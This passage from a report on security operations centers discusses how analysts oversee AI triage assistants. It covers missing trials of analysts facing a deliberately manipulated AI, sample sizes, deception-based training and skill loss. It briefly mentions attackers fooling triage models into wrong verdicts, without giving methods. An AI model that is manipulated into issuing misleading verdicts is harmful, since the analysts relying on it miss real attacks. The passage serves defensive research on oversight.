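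No published trial seems to combine professional analysts, a working AI assistant and deliberate manipulation of that assistant. The Microsoft trial had professional analysts and a real agent, but Bono swapped the verdicts himself. HAT-Lab had manipulated agents but no SOC analysts. Canale attacked working triage models, but in a simulated company. A company may have run such a trial privately, or a published one could have escaped notice. A survey of 119 publications by Ndichu and colleagues lists testing in real operations and resistance to attack among the field's persistent gaps, which fits the absence of such a trial but doesn't prove it.

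Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose analysts miss 46% of attacks when the AI is wrong by accident and 61% when an attacker has fooled it. A trial with one attack per analyst would need about 170 analysts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is about twice as many analysts in total as the Microsoft trial had. Giving each analyst several attacks would reduce the number needed, but would also make attacks more common than they are in real work.

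### Training with simulated deception

The same material can train analysts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people who oversee an AI train on cases that the AI is known to have got wrong. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Skitka's lessons on automation errors reduced only commission errors, and the letter-search experiments suggest that practice with one kind of deception may not help with another.

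Analysts need to find out afterwards how the exercise fooled them. Otherwise they may come away trusting the AI more, as some HAT-Lab participants did.

To check whether training works, a SOC could train half its analysts and test everyone a month later on deceptions that the training didn't include. The test should contain correct verdicts too. Otherwise, training that merely makes analysts suspicious of everything would look like a success.

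### Skill loss

Analysts who let an AI do the routine work may lose the skills they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced an AI that points out polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

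It isn't clear how far this carries over to triage, because judging an alert depends more on knowing the organization's systems than on the kind of visual skill needed to spot a polyp. But new analysts have traditionally learned what normal activity looks like by closing thousands of harmless alerts, and the AI now closes those alerts.

A SOC can track this by giving analysts planted cases without the AI's help and comparing their scores over time. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 83% to 73% would take about 265 planted cases before and 265 after, or about 27 per analyst each time. Regular practice without the AI might also prevent some of the loss. If each of the example SOC's ten analysts handled two flagged alerts a day unaided, and each alert took ten minutes longer than usual, the team would lose a little over three of its 80 hours a day, enough time for about 13 reviews.
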